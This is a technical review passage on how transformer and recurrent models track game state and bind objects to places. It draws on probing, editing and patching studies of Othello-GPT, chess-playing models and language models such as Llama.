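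A probe can sometimes read the board from a small network that doesn't use it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of several sizes. A single-layer network played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, but editing that board didn't change the network's moves accordingly. A four-layer network with one attention head per layer did respond to such edits. In the full eight-layer network, edits to single layers worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, where the probes were close to their highest accuracy.

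Othello-GPT also has other ways to find legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at a lower layer than the complete board. Filled squares outnumber empty ones from about that point, and as the board fills, every empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler test may be enough. Edits to the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may make a quick prediction first and then refine it using the board.

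### Why eight layers cannot replay sixty moves

Othello-GPT has 8 layers and represents most of the board correctly after four or five. A programmer would update the board after each move, but each update takes a transformer at least one layer, so Nanda and colleagues note that replaying a whole game this way would take 60 layers.

The models trained on shuffled objects avoided the same limit by merging neighbouring events into blocks. This works because two swaps always combine into one rearrangement, whatever the objects' order. Eight layers could fit the six rounds of merging needed to cover 60 moves, but a block of Othello moves has no comparably short summary, because the joint effect of two moves depends on which discs lie in their path. The mechanisms researchers have found in Othello-GPT also look different from a scan.

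One finding by Nanda and colleagues does resemble a step-by-step update. They trained a linear probe to identify the discs flipped by the latest move, which, along with the new disc, are all that changes from one board to the next. The probe was accurate from the middle layers on. When they subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for one disc, the network's moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disc had not flipped, and the errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

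In a smaller network for a 6-by-6 board, probes could also read the previous board at each position, almost as accurately as the current one. That network therefore has both the old state and the change available at the same position. It can't have received the finished old state from the position before, because a chain of such updates would need 31 layers, and the board was ready after about five.

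### Blank squares come straight from the tokens

The easiest thing to compute is which squares are blank. A square is blank until its token appears in the list, and the order of the moves makes no difference, so one round of attention is enough. Nanda and colleagues' probe could tell blank from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention and 98.9% after it.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note by one of the researchers on a later project, traces the computation through the first layer. For each playable square, the layer has one neuron that becomes active when a player has just moved there. Attention heads supply the older moves. One head copies the move before the latest, another copies the one before that, and several others spread their attention over every second move. The note examines only the two most recent earlier moves in detail,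 but the other heads' attention patterns suggest that the same method covers the rest. Computing blank squares this way is a simple form of per-position recomputation, much like the sum over tokens in the counting networks.

Heads in the higher layers also attend to every second move, and so to one player's moves. Hazineh and colleagues found that half of the third layer's heads attend to the moves of the player about to move and half to the opponent's. In the fourth layer, the split was about seven to one.

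The labels may explain why the network separates even and odd distances. "Mine" refers to the player about to move, so its meaning flips with every move. A head that attends an even number of moves back can therefore copy a disc's label unchanged, while one that attends an odd number back has to reverse it. The small networks that tracked a fast-moving hidden state also used one head for even distances and another for odd ones, with opposite signs.

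### Local rules for colour, and a rule that misfires

A disc's colour is harder to determine because it depends on the order of the moves. Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager proposed in 2024 that Othello-GPT computes colour with a bag of heuristics, meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board and are often but not always right. They could not rule out that the network also learns a single compact algorithm.

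*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another working note from the project, describes a rule that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when a player has just moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank. This makes sense because a disc on A4 often traps discs in the column below it, which then belong to the player who has just moved.

A single neuron in the second layer carries out the rule. A first-layer neuron that detects a move to A4 activates it, and another suppresses it if B4 is still blank. Three attention heads supply the information about whether anyone has played B4. In the game where the researcher first noticed the rule, the second-layer neuron accounted for 20% to 25% of that layer's shift of C4 towards "yours". Two similar neurons contributed about another 30%.

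The rule doesn't account for moves to A4 that trap discs along its row or a diagonal but not along the column. The researcher looked at 50 games and found 13 in which B4 or C4 didn't become "yours" after a move to A4. In six of them, one of the two squares was blank, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one square held a disc that was still "mine", and the neuron fired anyway.

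Later layers corrected all seven errors. In one game, both B4 and C4 should have been "mine" after the move. The probe classified both as "yours" after the third layer, gave an ambiguous result after the fourth, and classified both as "mine" after the fifth. In the other six games, the correction took between two and five layers. An exact step-by-step update would never produce such intermediate errors, because it would start from the correct previous board and flip only the discs A4 had trapped.

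*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) searched for rules like this on a large scale. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

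One test of the trees switched off the neurons whose trees respond to a particular pattern of three squares that makes a certain move legal. With squares near the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where the move depended on that pattern, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. This tenfold difference supports the trees, but the probability stayed above that threshold in most positions, so the network must have other ways of predicting the move.

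The result is better evidence of how the network chooses moves than of how it assembles the board. The rule-like neurons are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, where the board is largely complete and the network computes which moves are legal. Singh and colleagues describe the lower layers, which build the board, as more distributed. Their trees also take the correct board as input, so they can't show how the network derives it.

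### Copying a disc's colour from earlier moves

Singh and colleagues cite one mechanism that their rules don't cover. In 2025, after a bachelor's thesis project, Maar proposed that attention copies each disc's colour from earlier positions, and that the feed-forward part then adds the new disc and flips any discs the new one traps. He called the copying step the "previous color circuit".

A head copies by taking a weighted average of what the layer below computed about a disc at many earlier moves, giving less weight to moves further back. Positions where the disc had just flipped contribute a stronger signal. The average is therefore close to the colour the disc took at its last flip, which is the colour it had just before the latest move.

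Maar follows the disc on D3 through the second layer at position 19, with Black about to move. The disc turned black at position 16 and stayed black, but the network wrongly represents it as white at position 18, and again at position 19 before the second layer's attention. The first layer's output at position 16 includes the flip. The second layer's attention gives position 16 the largest weight, and the representation of D3 changes to black. For instance, if the flip counted 3 towards black and the mistaken reading counted 1 towards white, the sum would favour black by 2.

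Black is correct for D3 until White's latest move flips the disc. The feed-forward part of the second layer has a neuron that responds when a disc on F5, G6 or H7 traps a diagonal line ending at C2. This neuron marks D3 as flipped and correctly changes it to white. The layer's estimate for D3 has thus gone from white to black and back to white, and the first white was right only by luck.

The second half of this process looks like incremental tracking, since it combines the old colour with a new move to get the new colour. However, attention assembles the old colour from rough versions of the board at many positions, one layer down, rather than reading it from a finished board at position 18. If the most recent version is wrong, the others can outweigh it. Of all the mechanisms found in Othello-GPT, this one best fits the middle ground between carrying a state and recomputing it, because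 later positions read stored partial results about the board and each layer improves them.

Maar tested the idea on 64,000 games. He kept only the parts of the residual stream that encode whether a disc is mine, yours or just flipped, along with the average vector, and passed them through the attention layers. The resulting colours matched those from the real attention output 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. For some combinations of layer, move and square, the agreement reached 97%. With the "flipped" information alone, it was 76.8%. Maar concludes that the circuit is a rough approximation and that the network does something more complicated.

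Two further observations fit the account. The board read from each layer was very accurate up to a certain move and less accurate after it, as expected if each layer extends the stretch of the game that the network has worked out. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had found earlier that small non-linear probes read a disc best when it had kept its colour for some time, but not for too long. Later layers still have to process a recent flip, and an old one gets little weight in the average.

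The other half of Maar's theory, that neurons matching specific rules flip the discs, failed its test. He defined a rule for every way of trapping a line, given by the disc at its far end, the direction, and the number of discs in between, from one to six. He then looked for neurons that matched each rule. To test whether these neurons were enough to flip discs correctly, Maar replaced each other neuron's output with its average. The flips were no more accurate than when he did this to every neuron, except in later layers, where the rules matched so many neurons that much of the layer stayed intact.

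Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules. He tested only one kind of rule, checked his code thoroughly on only one example, and says a bug is possible. The neuron in the D3 example behaved as predicted, so some neurons seem to follow such rules even if the whole set doesn't explain flipping.

Maar also found that, oddly, the last layer's feed-forward part needs little more than the first layer's output and the output of the last layer's own attention. When he removed everything else from its input, illegal predictions rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. Attention can read the current position as well as earlier ones, so this doesn't prove that the final prediction draws on boards from earlier moves, but it makes testing for this with an edit more interesting.

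### Whether a collection of local rules is an algorithm

Some readers objected to the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. One pointed to the standard circuit for adding two numbers in constant depth. Each of its gates performs a trivial operation on a few bits, and no single gate looks like addition. An ordinary program that checks legal moves by looping over squares and directions also runs as a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if they all ran at once.

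The reader suggested a criterion based on uniformity in complexity theory, where a family of circuits is uniform if one short program can generate the circuit for every input size. By analogy, Othello-GPT's rules would count as an algorithm if a short description could generate them all, for example "for every square, direction and length, check whether the line is trapped".

Another reader argued that the architecture leaves few alternatives. A single component couldn't work out which discs each move flips, because it would need to know who owned the discs before the move. That depends on its own output at earlier positions, which a layer can't read. The network must therefore use partly computed information about the past. One way to do this is to apply rules that are probably right and then correct the results.

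The objection seems right that finding many local rules doesn't show that the network lacks a systematic method, since any fast parallel method would be made of local steps. But the evidence so far is against these particular rules forming a regular set. Maar's regular list of flipping rules didn't account for the flips, and the A4 rule leaves out a condition that any exact rule would include. A parallel algorithm may contain wrong branches that later steps suppress, though, so the misfires don't settle whether the set is regular. Both sides accept that the network can't build each board from the finished board before it.

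### Networks that learn two games, and illegal moves

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same depth and width on two games at once. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The same sequence of moves can then be legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the network has to allow for both boards until a move shows which game is being played.

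The model tracked both games' boards mostly with one shared representation. Probe directions learned from standard Othello could edit the variant's board nearly as well as directions learned from the variant itself. The representations of the two boards differed mainly on squares where the games tend to disagree. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers determines which game's rules the model uses for its prediction. Chawla and colleagues tested this on move sequences that fitted both games, looking at next moves that are legal in only one. Standard Othello's moves received 48% of the probability, and steering the circuit raised this to 68% or lowered it to 1%.

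In a second variant, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a new disc only has to touch one of the player's own. Random games under these rules soon include a move that standard Othello forbids, so a list that still fits both games after a dozen moves almost certainly comes from standard Othello. The network therefore gained little by keeping the variant's board as well. At the fifth layer, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's with 67%. When Chawla and colleagues steered the second layer towards the variant, accuracy on the variant's board rose to 77%. The second layer's information about the rules evidently still affects how the next few layers fill in the board. This is easier to explain if those layers are assembling the board than if they are passing on a finished one.

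Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked what happens inside Othello-GPT when a game contains an illegal move. They measured the distance between the residual stream at each move and at the next, and compared the four distances before a given move with the four starting at it. The distances tended to get smaller after an illegal move. A score based on this change ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, and 76% of the time if the illegal move trapped no discs.

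An illegal move affects what the network computes at later positions, but this could happen without the network carrying a board forward from one position to the next, because the move stays in the list and every later position can read it directly. A network that relied only on the board would treat two games the same way once they reached the same board. Cao and colleagues note that a version of Othello-GPT trained on random games does this, but a version trained on championship games does not.

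## Chess: tracking pieces from move records

In chess, a square almost always keeps its contents until a move starts or ends there, whereas one move in Othello can flip discs all over the board. A transformer can therefore find much of a chess position by looking up the last move that touched each square. Transformers learn to report whole chess positions accurately, but recurrent networks need fewer layers to do it. The transformers have too few layers to update the board one move at a time, but the results don't show what they do instead.

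### Which moves each fact depends on

UCI, a common notation, records a move as its starting square and its ending square, without naming the piece. Take a game that begins with seven moves, counting each player's turn as one move:

e2e4, b8c6, e4e5, d7d5, e1e2, c6b8, e2e1.

White has advanced a pawn twice and moved the king out and back. Black has moved a knight out and back and advanced a pawn.

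| Fact after the seventh move | Moves to consult |
|---|---|
| e4 is empty | e4e5, the last move to touch e4 |
| e5 has a white pawn | e4e5, then e2e4, then the starting position |
| e1 has the white king | e2e1, then e1e2, then the starting position |
| White can no longer castle | e1e2, the king's first move |
| No en passant capture is possible | e2e1, the latest move |
| The halfmove clock is at 3 | d7d5, and the number of moves after it |
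| It is Black's turn in round 4 | The number of moves so far |

Castling moves the king and a rook together, and a player may do it only if neither piece has moved. White has lost this right even though the king is back on e1, so the board alone doesn't show whether a player may castle. En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it. After d7d5, the white pawn on e5 could have captured this way, but only on the next move. The halfmove clock counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a player can claim a draw after a long run without either.

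A model can tell that e4 is empty from one past move. To identify a piece, it has to trace the piece back from square to square, but it can do this for all the pieces in parallel. The clock and the round number require counting. The clock also depends on earlier boards, since a move counts as a capture only if an enemy piece stood on its ending square. A few moves change squares that don't appear in their notation. Castling, written as e1g1, also moves the rook from h1 to f1, and an en passant capture removes a pawn from a square beside the capturing pawn.

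In the notation most chess books use, "Nf3" means that a knight has moved to f3. The reader can look up the piece but has to work out which square it left.

### Asking a model where the pieces are

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games in UCI notation, with one token per square. They tested it with prompts instead of a trained probe. Each prompt contained the first 51 to 100 moves of a new game, followed by the square of a piece, and the model's next token was its prediction of where that piece would go. A model that confuses a bishop with a knight, or misses a piece in the way, will often predict an illegal square. The predicted square was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next in the real game, and 91.9% of the time for other movable pieces.

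To test directly whether a model could locate pieces, they trained another model with piece letters added to 15% of the moves. Each test prompt was a series of moves without piece letters, followed by a single letter, such as N for knight. When the letter matched the type of piece that moved next in the game, the model gave the square of a movable piece of that type 100.0% of the time. For other types, it did so 99.6% of the time. With only 15,000 training games, these figures fell to 91.3% and 89.3%.

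Both tests read the answer at the last token of the prompt, after the prompt has specified which piece the question is about. The model could have looked up that piece at that point without ever representing the complete board.

Toshniwal and colleagues also limited attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves. In models trained on 50,000 games, this lowered the share of predicted ending squares that were legal from 92.9% to 86.0%. An LSTM, which can use earlier moves only through its memory, scored 73.8%. They conclude that the transformer relies on the whole game history, although the current board position would be enough to determine the legal moves. The test doesn't rule out that the transformer reuses stored results. In a 12-layer network, information from older moves can still pass in stages through tokens inside the window, and a shorter window makes this harder too.

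In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar (2024) examined how information flows through this model, across positions and up through the layers. For each of its 144 heads, they averaged attention over the first ten moves of 1,000 games. Thirty-seven heads showed one of four regular patterns, and 32 of these heads were in the first seven layers. Twenty heads attended to one player's past moves, which was the most common pattern. Others attended only to starting squares or only to ending squares, and two attended exactly four tokens back, to the same part of the same player's previous move.

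Applying the model's output matrix to the vector after each layer showed what the model would predict if it stopped there. Plausible moves appeared early. By the ninth layer, the prediction was close to the final one, with a median cosine similarity of 92%, but the top choice typically emerged only in the last three layers.

Separating starting squares from ending squares would help with lookup, because a move empties one and fills the other. But Davis and Sukthankar deliberately did not study how the model represents the board, and averaging attention across games can hide the most relevant heads. A head that finds the last move to touch c6 attends to a different token in each game, so its attention would look diffuse when averaged over a thousand games. Most pieces are also still on their starting squares during the first ten moves.

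### A board that probes can read and edit

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games, which the models processed one character at a time in the form "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". A linear probe for each square classified it as empty or as one of the 12 pieces. White's and Black's turns needed separate probes because the models, like Othello-GPT, encode pieces as "mine" and "yours".

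Karvonen's code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, includes a function that selects every full stop in the game record as a place to train a probe. The full stop comes after the round number and just before White's move. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) also read the board at the token before White's move in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. The text hasn't yet indicated which piece will move, so recovering the full board at that point is stronger evidence of a general representation than recovering information about one piece.

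The best probes identified 99.1% of squares in the 8-layer model, after layer 6, and 99.6% in the 16-layer model, after layer 12. Probes on untrained networks identified about 75%. The 16-layer model took twice as many layers to reach about the same accuracy, so it evidently doesn't compute the full board as early as it could.

Karvonen then tested whether the models use this board. He picked a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the residual stream, and sampled the next move five times without changing the text. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% when he made no edit. In the 8-layer model, the share was 41.0% without an edit. Editing only the fifth layer raised it to 85.5%, but editing the last layer raised it only to 42.5%, so the model had probably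 finished using the board by then. The test covered only the next move, so it doesn't show whether the deletion would affect later ones.

Karvonen's post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* reports 99.2% accuracy per square. A reader pointed out that this figure is compatible with only half of all positions being completely right. The post also lists how the model computes the board as an open question. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* has since proposed an algorithm for a similar model.

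### Exact positions from ten million games

Walker and Lyons (2026) set a stricter standard in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move as 75 labels: 64 for the squares, one for whose turn it is, four for castling rights, two for en passant, and two each for the halfmove clock and the round number. A position counts as exact only if all 75 labels are right. The labels don't include earlier positions, which players need to claim a draw by repetition.

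They compared a transformer with three recurrent designs whose updates can mix the numbers in memory: Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, Mamba-3, and SLiCE. SLiCE splits its memory into blocks of eight numbers and multiplies each block by a matrix that depends on the latest move. Each design came in four sizes, from one layer and about 3 million parameters to six layers and about 40 million.

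Walker and Lyons tested the networks on three sets of 10,000 games each. The first contained human games, which averaged 69 moves. The second contained games of random legal moves, which averaged 328 moves. For the third, they cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones. Random play leads to positions that human players would rarely reach.

| Exact positions | Human games, 2 layers | Human games, 6 layers | Shortened random games, 2 layers | Shortened random games, 6 layers | Full random games, 6 layers |
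|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4% | 99.96% | 39.1% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 96.6% | 99.95% | 74.7% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1% | 99.99% | 81.6% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1% | 99.96% | 88.4% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

With one or two layers, all the recurrent networks did much better than the transformer on every test. With six layers, all four networks were nearly perfect on human games, and the transformer overtook SLiCE on the shortened random games and Gated DeltaNet on the full ones. The margins of error don't overlap on the shortened games, but they account only for the choice of test games, so training the same designs again could change the order.

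Memorised games don't explain the results on human play. About 17% of the test positions followed a sequence of moves that also occurred in training, but the six-layer networks were still 99.93% to 99.98% accurate on the rest. Every individual move in the random games had also appeared in training.

The type of memory update also mattered. On the shortened random games, SLiCE beat a version that can't mix memory entries by 5 to 22 percentage points, and Mamba-3 beat Mamba-2 by 3 to 13, but the stronger model in each pair also had more parameters. Gated DeltaNet allows a fairer comparison because permitting negative eigenvalues adds no parameters. Permitting them raised the score by 8 points with two layers and 2 points with four, but lowered it by 0.15 points with six. This fits the theory that mixing helps with tracking state, though the benefit can disappear in deeper networks.

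### Errors by game length and by part of the position

In the full random games, the six-layer networks started out almost perfect and then failed at different points.

| Exact positions, by moves played | 0–20 | 80–100 | 160–180 | 240–260 | 320–340 | 400–420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.99% | 89.8% | 80.0% | 72.8% | 37.6% | 0.04% |
| SLiCE | 99.98% | 86.5% | 80.2% | 82.0% | 34.5% | 14.3% |
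| Mamba-3 | 100% | 96.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.98% | 95.1% | 86.8% | 13.2% | 1.3% | 0% |

After 500 moves, no network predicted any position entirely correctly, but each predicted 93% to 97% of the individual labels correctly. A single wrong counter makes the whole position count as wrong, and few human games last long enough to provide training examples of the highest round numbers.

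| Part of the position fully correct, full random games | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 squares | 81.3% | 85.0% | 92.1% | 87.4% |
| Turn, castling and en passant | 97.5% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Halfmove clock and round number | 84.9% | 84.8% | 87.0% | 65.9% |
| Everything | 72.9% | 73.5% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Gated DeltaNet came last overall because it did poorly on the counters. On the board, all three recurrent networks beat the transformer, even at the largest size. SLiCE was no better than the transformer at tracking facts that accumulate, such as the clock, although a running memory might be expected to help most with these. Castling and en passant were easy for every network, as expected, since a few identifiable moves settle them. The board score is harder to compare with the others because it requires 64 correct labels at once.

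### What could identify the mechanism

The six-layer transformer got every position right in 99.6% of the human games, most of which had far too many moves for six layers to process one at a time. It could instead have traced each piece back through its moves, merged moves in blocks, or combined rough boards from earlier positions, as Othello-GPT seems to do. All three methods would produce the same output. The drop in accuracy on random games doesn't show which one the transformer used, and it can't be a sign of recomputation in particular, because the recurrent networks' accuracy dropped too.

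A causal test could use the fact that UCI notation doesn't name the piece. In the opening above, the piece on c6 is a knight only because b8c6 moved it there from b8. An experimenter could edit the vectors at b8c6 to encode a bishop, leave the text unchanged, and have the model predict, after e1e2, where the piece on c6 will go. A bishop could go to b5, which a knight couldn't reach. If the predictions shift toward bishop moves, they depend on a result stored at b8c6.

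The experimenter would also have to edit the piece only at e1e2, the latest move, to tell whether the model looked up the stored result directly or received it through a board that later positions had passed along. A model that carries the board forward should then treat the piece as a bishop, while one that looks up the piece's last move should still treat it as a knight. If neither edit has any effect, the model may be tracing the piece from the raw moves, or it may store the piece's identity in so many places that a single edit can't override the rest.

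## Static facts in a text: how models link objects to places

The chess experiment described above would test whether a model stores a piece's identity at one move and reads it at a later one. Researchers have run similar tests on language models using simpler facts that stay true for the whole text, such as which object is in which box. They found that models record the link between an object and its place as they read the text, then look it up when they need it to answer a question.

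### An early claim about described situations

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) argued in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* that language models represent the situation a text describes, and that they do so at the words that mention each object. They fine-tuned BART and T5 on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts are records of a text adventure game in which a player handles objects and containers.

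For Alchemy, a linear probe predicted a beaker's contents after all the instructions, using only the vectors at the beaker's opening description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". With T5, the probe was right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for guessing that nothing had changed, but it got every beaker right in only 14.3% of cases. In TextWorld, it was right about 96.9% of objects and object pairs, and about the whole situation in 53.8% of cases.

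In Alchemy, information about a beaker's state was mostly found at the words describing that beaker. Probes that read another beaker's description did barely better than always guessing the most common outcome. In TextWorld, reading an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

Li, Nye and Andreas then edited the vectors. They took two texts with the same opening, then had the first beaker drained at the end of the first text and the second beaker drained at the end of the second. They copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. If the model uses these vectors, it should now treat both beakers as empty. The share of next instructions consistent with both beakers being empty rose from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART.

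The edit shows that the models use the encoded situation, but not that they track it from left to right. In BART and T5, the encoder reads the whole text in both directions before the decoder writes anything. A later instruction could therefore change the vectors for the words "the second beaker has". In a causal model, these vectors would be identical in both texts, so copying them would change nothing.

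### Tags that mark what belongs together

A causal model has to solve the problem differently. Take this text:

The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The next word should be "peach". The text mentions two objects and two boxes, so the model needs to represent which object goes with which box. Researchers call this binding. The vector at "peach" can't contain the box, because the model computes that vector before reading "Box 1". But the vectors at "peach" and "1" could contain the same tag, such as "second in the list", which the model could later use to match them.

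Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found tags of this kind and called them binding IDs. In their main task, a text might place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for Bob's city. They propose that the vector for an item in the k-th pair is a sum,

Γ(x, k) = f(x) + b(k),

where f(x) represents the item itself and b(k) is the tag. Names and countries have separate versions of f and b. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

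They tested this on LLaMA-30B, mostly with two pairs per text. In one experiment, they replaced the vectors at the first country with those from the first country in another text, such as Italy. The model then placed Alice in Italy's capital and still answered correctly about Bob. In another, they changed the rotary position encoding to swap the positions of the two countries' vectors, or of the two names' vectors. The answers hardly changed, so the link depends on the vectors' contents, not their positions.

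The most direct test swapped only the tags. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors for the second country in each of 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries cancel out, leaving the difference between the two tags. They added this difference to "France" and subtracted it from "Thailand", which should link Alice to Thailand and Bob to France.

| Edit | Correct about Alice (first name) | Correct about Bob (second name) |
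|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original pairs, as the theory predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and only 47% with tags from one based on biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used another method, so the use of binding IDs is common but not universal.

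*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traces much of the tag to the order in which a text mentions things. The model encodes this order in a small part of the vector, and editing that part changes which items the model pairs. When each object has several attributes, one number may not be enough. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors indexed by both entity and relation, like the row and column of a table, so a model can link a boot to one country that makes it and another that bans it.

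### From the box label to the object

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified the attention heads that find the object in a box. Llama-7B answered 66% of their questions about texts with seven boxes correctly, compared with 14% for guessing. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to another. Working backwards from the answer, they found 72 heads in four groups, counting a head again if it also works at another token. For the peach, information passes through the groups in this order.

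| Heads | Token where they work | Layers, counted from 0 | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 structure readers | First "1" | 8–12 | Attend to the other words in the clause about Box 1 |
| 20 position detectors | "1" in the question | 1–13 | Read the first "1" and pick up the object's place in the list |
| 7 position transmitters | Final "the" | 11–19 | Bring that place from the question's "1" |
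| 40 value fetchers | Final "the" | 14–29 | Use the place to attend to "peach" and copy the word |

The model copies the word "peach" directly from its own token to the end of the text. It uses the box label only to determine where to find that token.

To test what the heads in the middle pass on, the researchers used two texts with different objects. In the first text, the correct answer was "computer", the third object. In the second, it was "document", the first object, and the third object was "cross". The researchers copied the output of the position transmitters from the first text into the second. If these heads passed on the object, the model should have answered "computer", but it tended to answer "cross", evidently because they had passed on "third". A search for the heads behind this effect found that 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors encoded the place, while all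 40 value fetchers encoded the object.

When the researchers replaced the output of all the other heads with its average, the 72 heads still got 66% right. The circuit isn't complete, though, because other heads can partly replace the position transmitters. Without the transmitters, the circuit's accuracy fell to 2%, but the full model's fell only to 23%. The evidence about the structure readers is the weakest. None of the three tests identified what they encode, so they are named for their attention pattern, and the full model still got 58% right without them.

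The same heads accounted for most of the performance of three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Two of these, trained on arithmetic, got 82% of the questions right. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues copied the value fetchers' output from these two models into the original model, which raised its accuracy to the same level.

### Looking back for a character's belief

Many of the same researchers found a more general version of this method in larger models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses short stories about two people in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to answer what one of them believes a container holds. If that person did not see it being filled, the correct answer is "unknown".

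In a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information, such as "first character", to two tokens. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to information the model may need, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention copies the payload to the later token.

The model uses two lookbacks to answer a question about Bob's bottle. At the token "beer", it has stored the address "first character, first object" with the payload "first drink". The question provides a pointer that matches this address, so the final token receives "first drink". The second lookback uses "first drink" as the pointer to the same "beer" token, and this time the payload is the word "beer".

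Prakash, Shapira and colleagues tested each step on 80 pairs of stories, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For the last step, the original story's answer was "coffee", its second drink. The other story reversed the order of the people and containers and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", its first drink. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the other story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model always answered "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the vector at those layers must have contained "first drink" rather than the drink itself.

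The researchers found the stored addresses by swapping the order information at "beer" and "coffee" while leaving the words unchanged. The model's answer switched to the other drink most reliably when they made the swap at layers 33 to 38. The order information came from the words for the people and containers, where it was present at layers 20 to 34. Swapping it there changed the answer only if the researchers kept the vectors at the drink words fixed. Otherwise, the address and the pointer changed together and still matched.

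Some stories add that Bob can see what Carla does. This sentence comes too late to change the vectors stored at "coffee", so the model seems to use another lookback. When the researchers switched the sentence from "cannot observe" to "can observe", copying its vectors changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying those at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, they had to copy both, which is consistent with the address being in one place and the pointer in the other. They could not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves, but it may be the order tag of the person being watched.

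*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports a similar result for a text in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. The stored colour does not record whose belief it is. The model's computation at the question determines which colour it retrieves.

### Long lists blur the order

Most of these experiments used only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups. It used pairs of texts designed to distinguish three ways of retrieving an item, and found that models combine all three.

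| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other text | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the final token's vector from the other text into the original, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector contains a place in the list, "second", the model should answer "jam" (what they call the positional mechanism). If it contains the name in the question, "Ann", the model should answer "ale" (the lexical mechanism). If it contains a pointer to the answer's own token, the model should answer "pie" (the reflexive mechanism).

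The model needs such a pointer because attention is causal. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find Tim, but the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", retrieve it when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to "Tim". The peach example has the same form, since the object comes before its box.

To check that the vector contained a pointer and not the answer, the researchers changed the other text so that its answer was "cod", a word that wasn't in the original. Copying the vector before retrieval didn't make the model output "cod", but copying it one layer later did.

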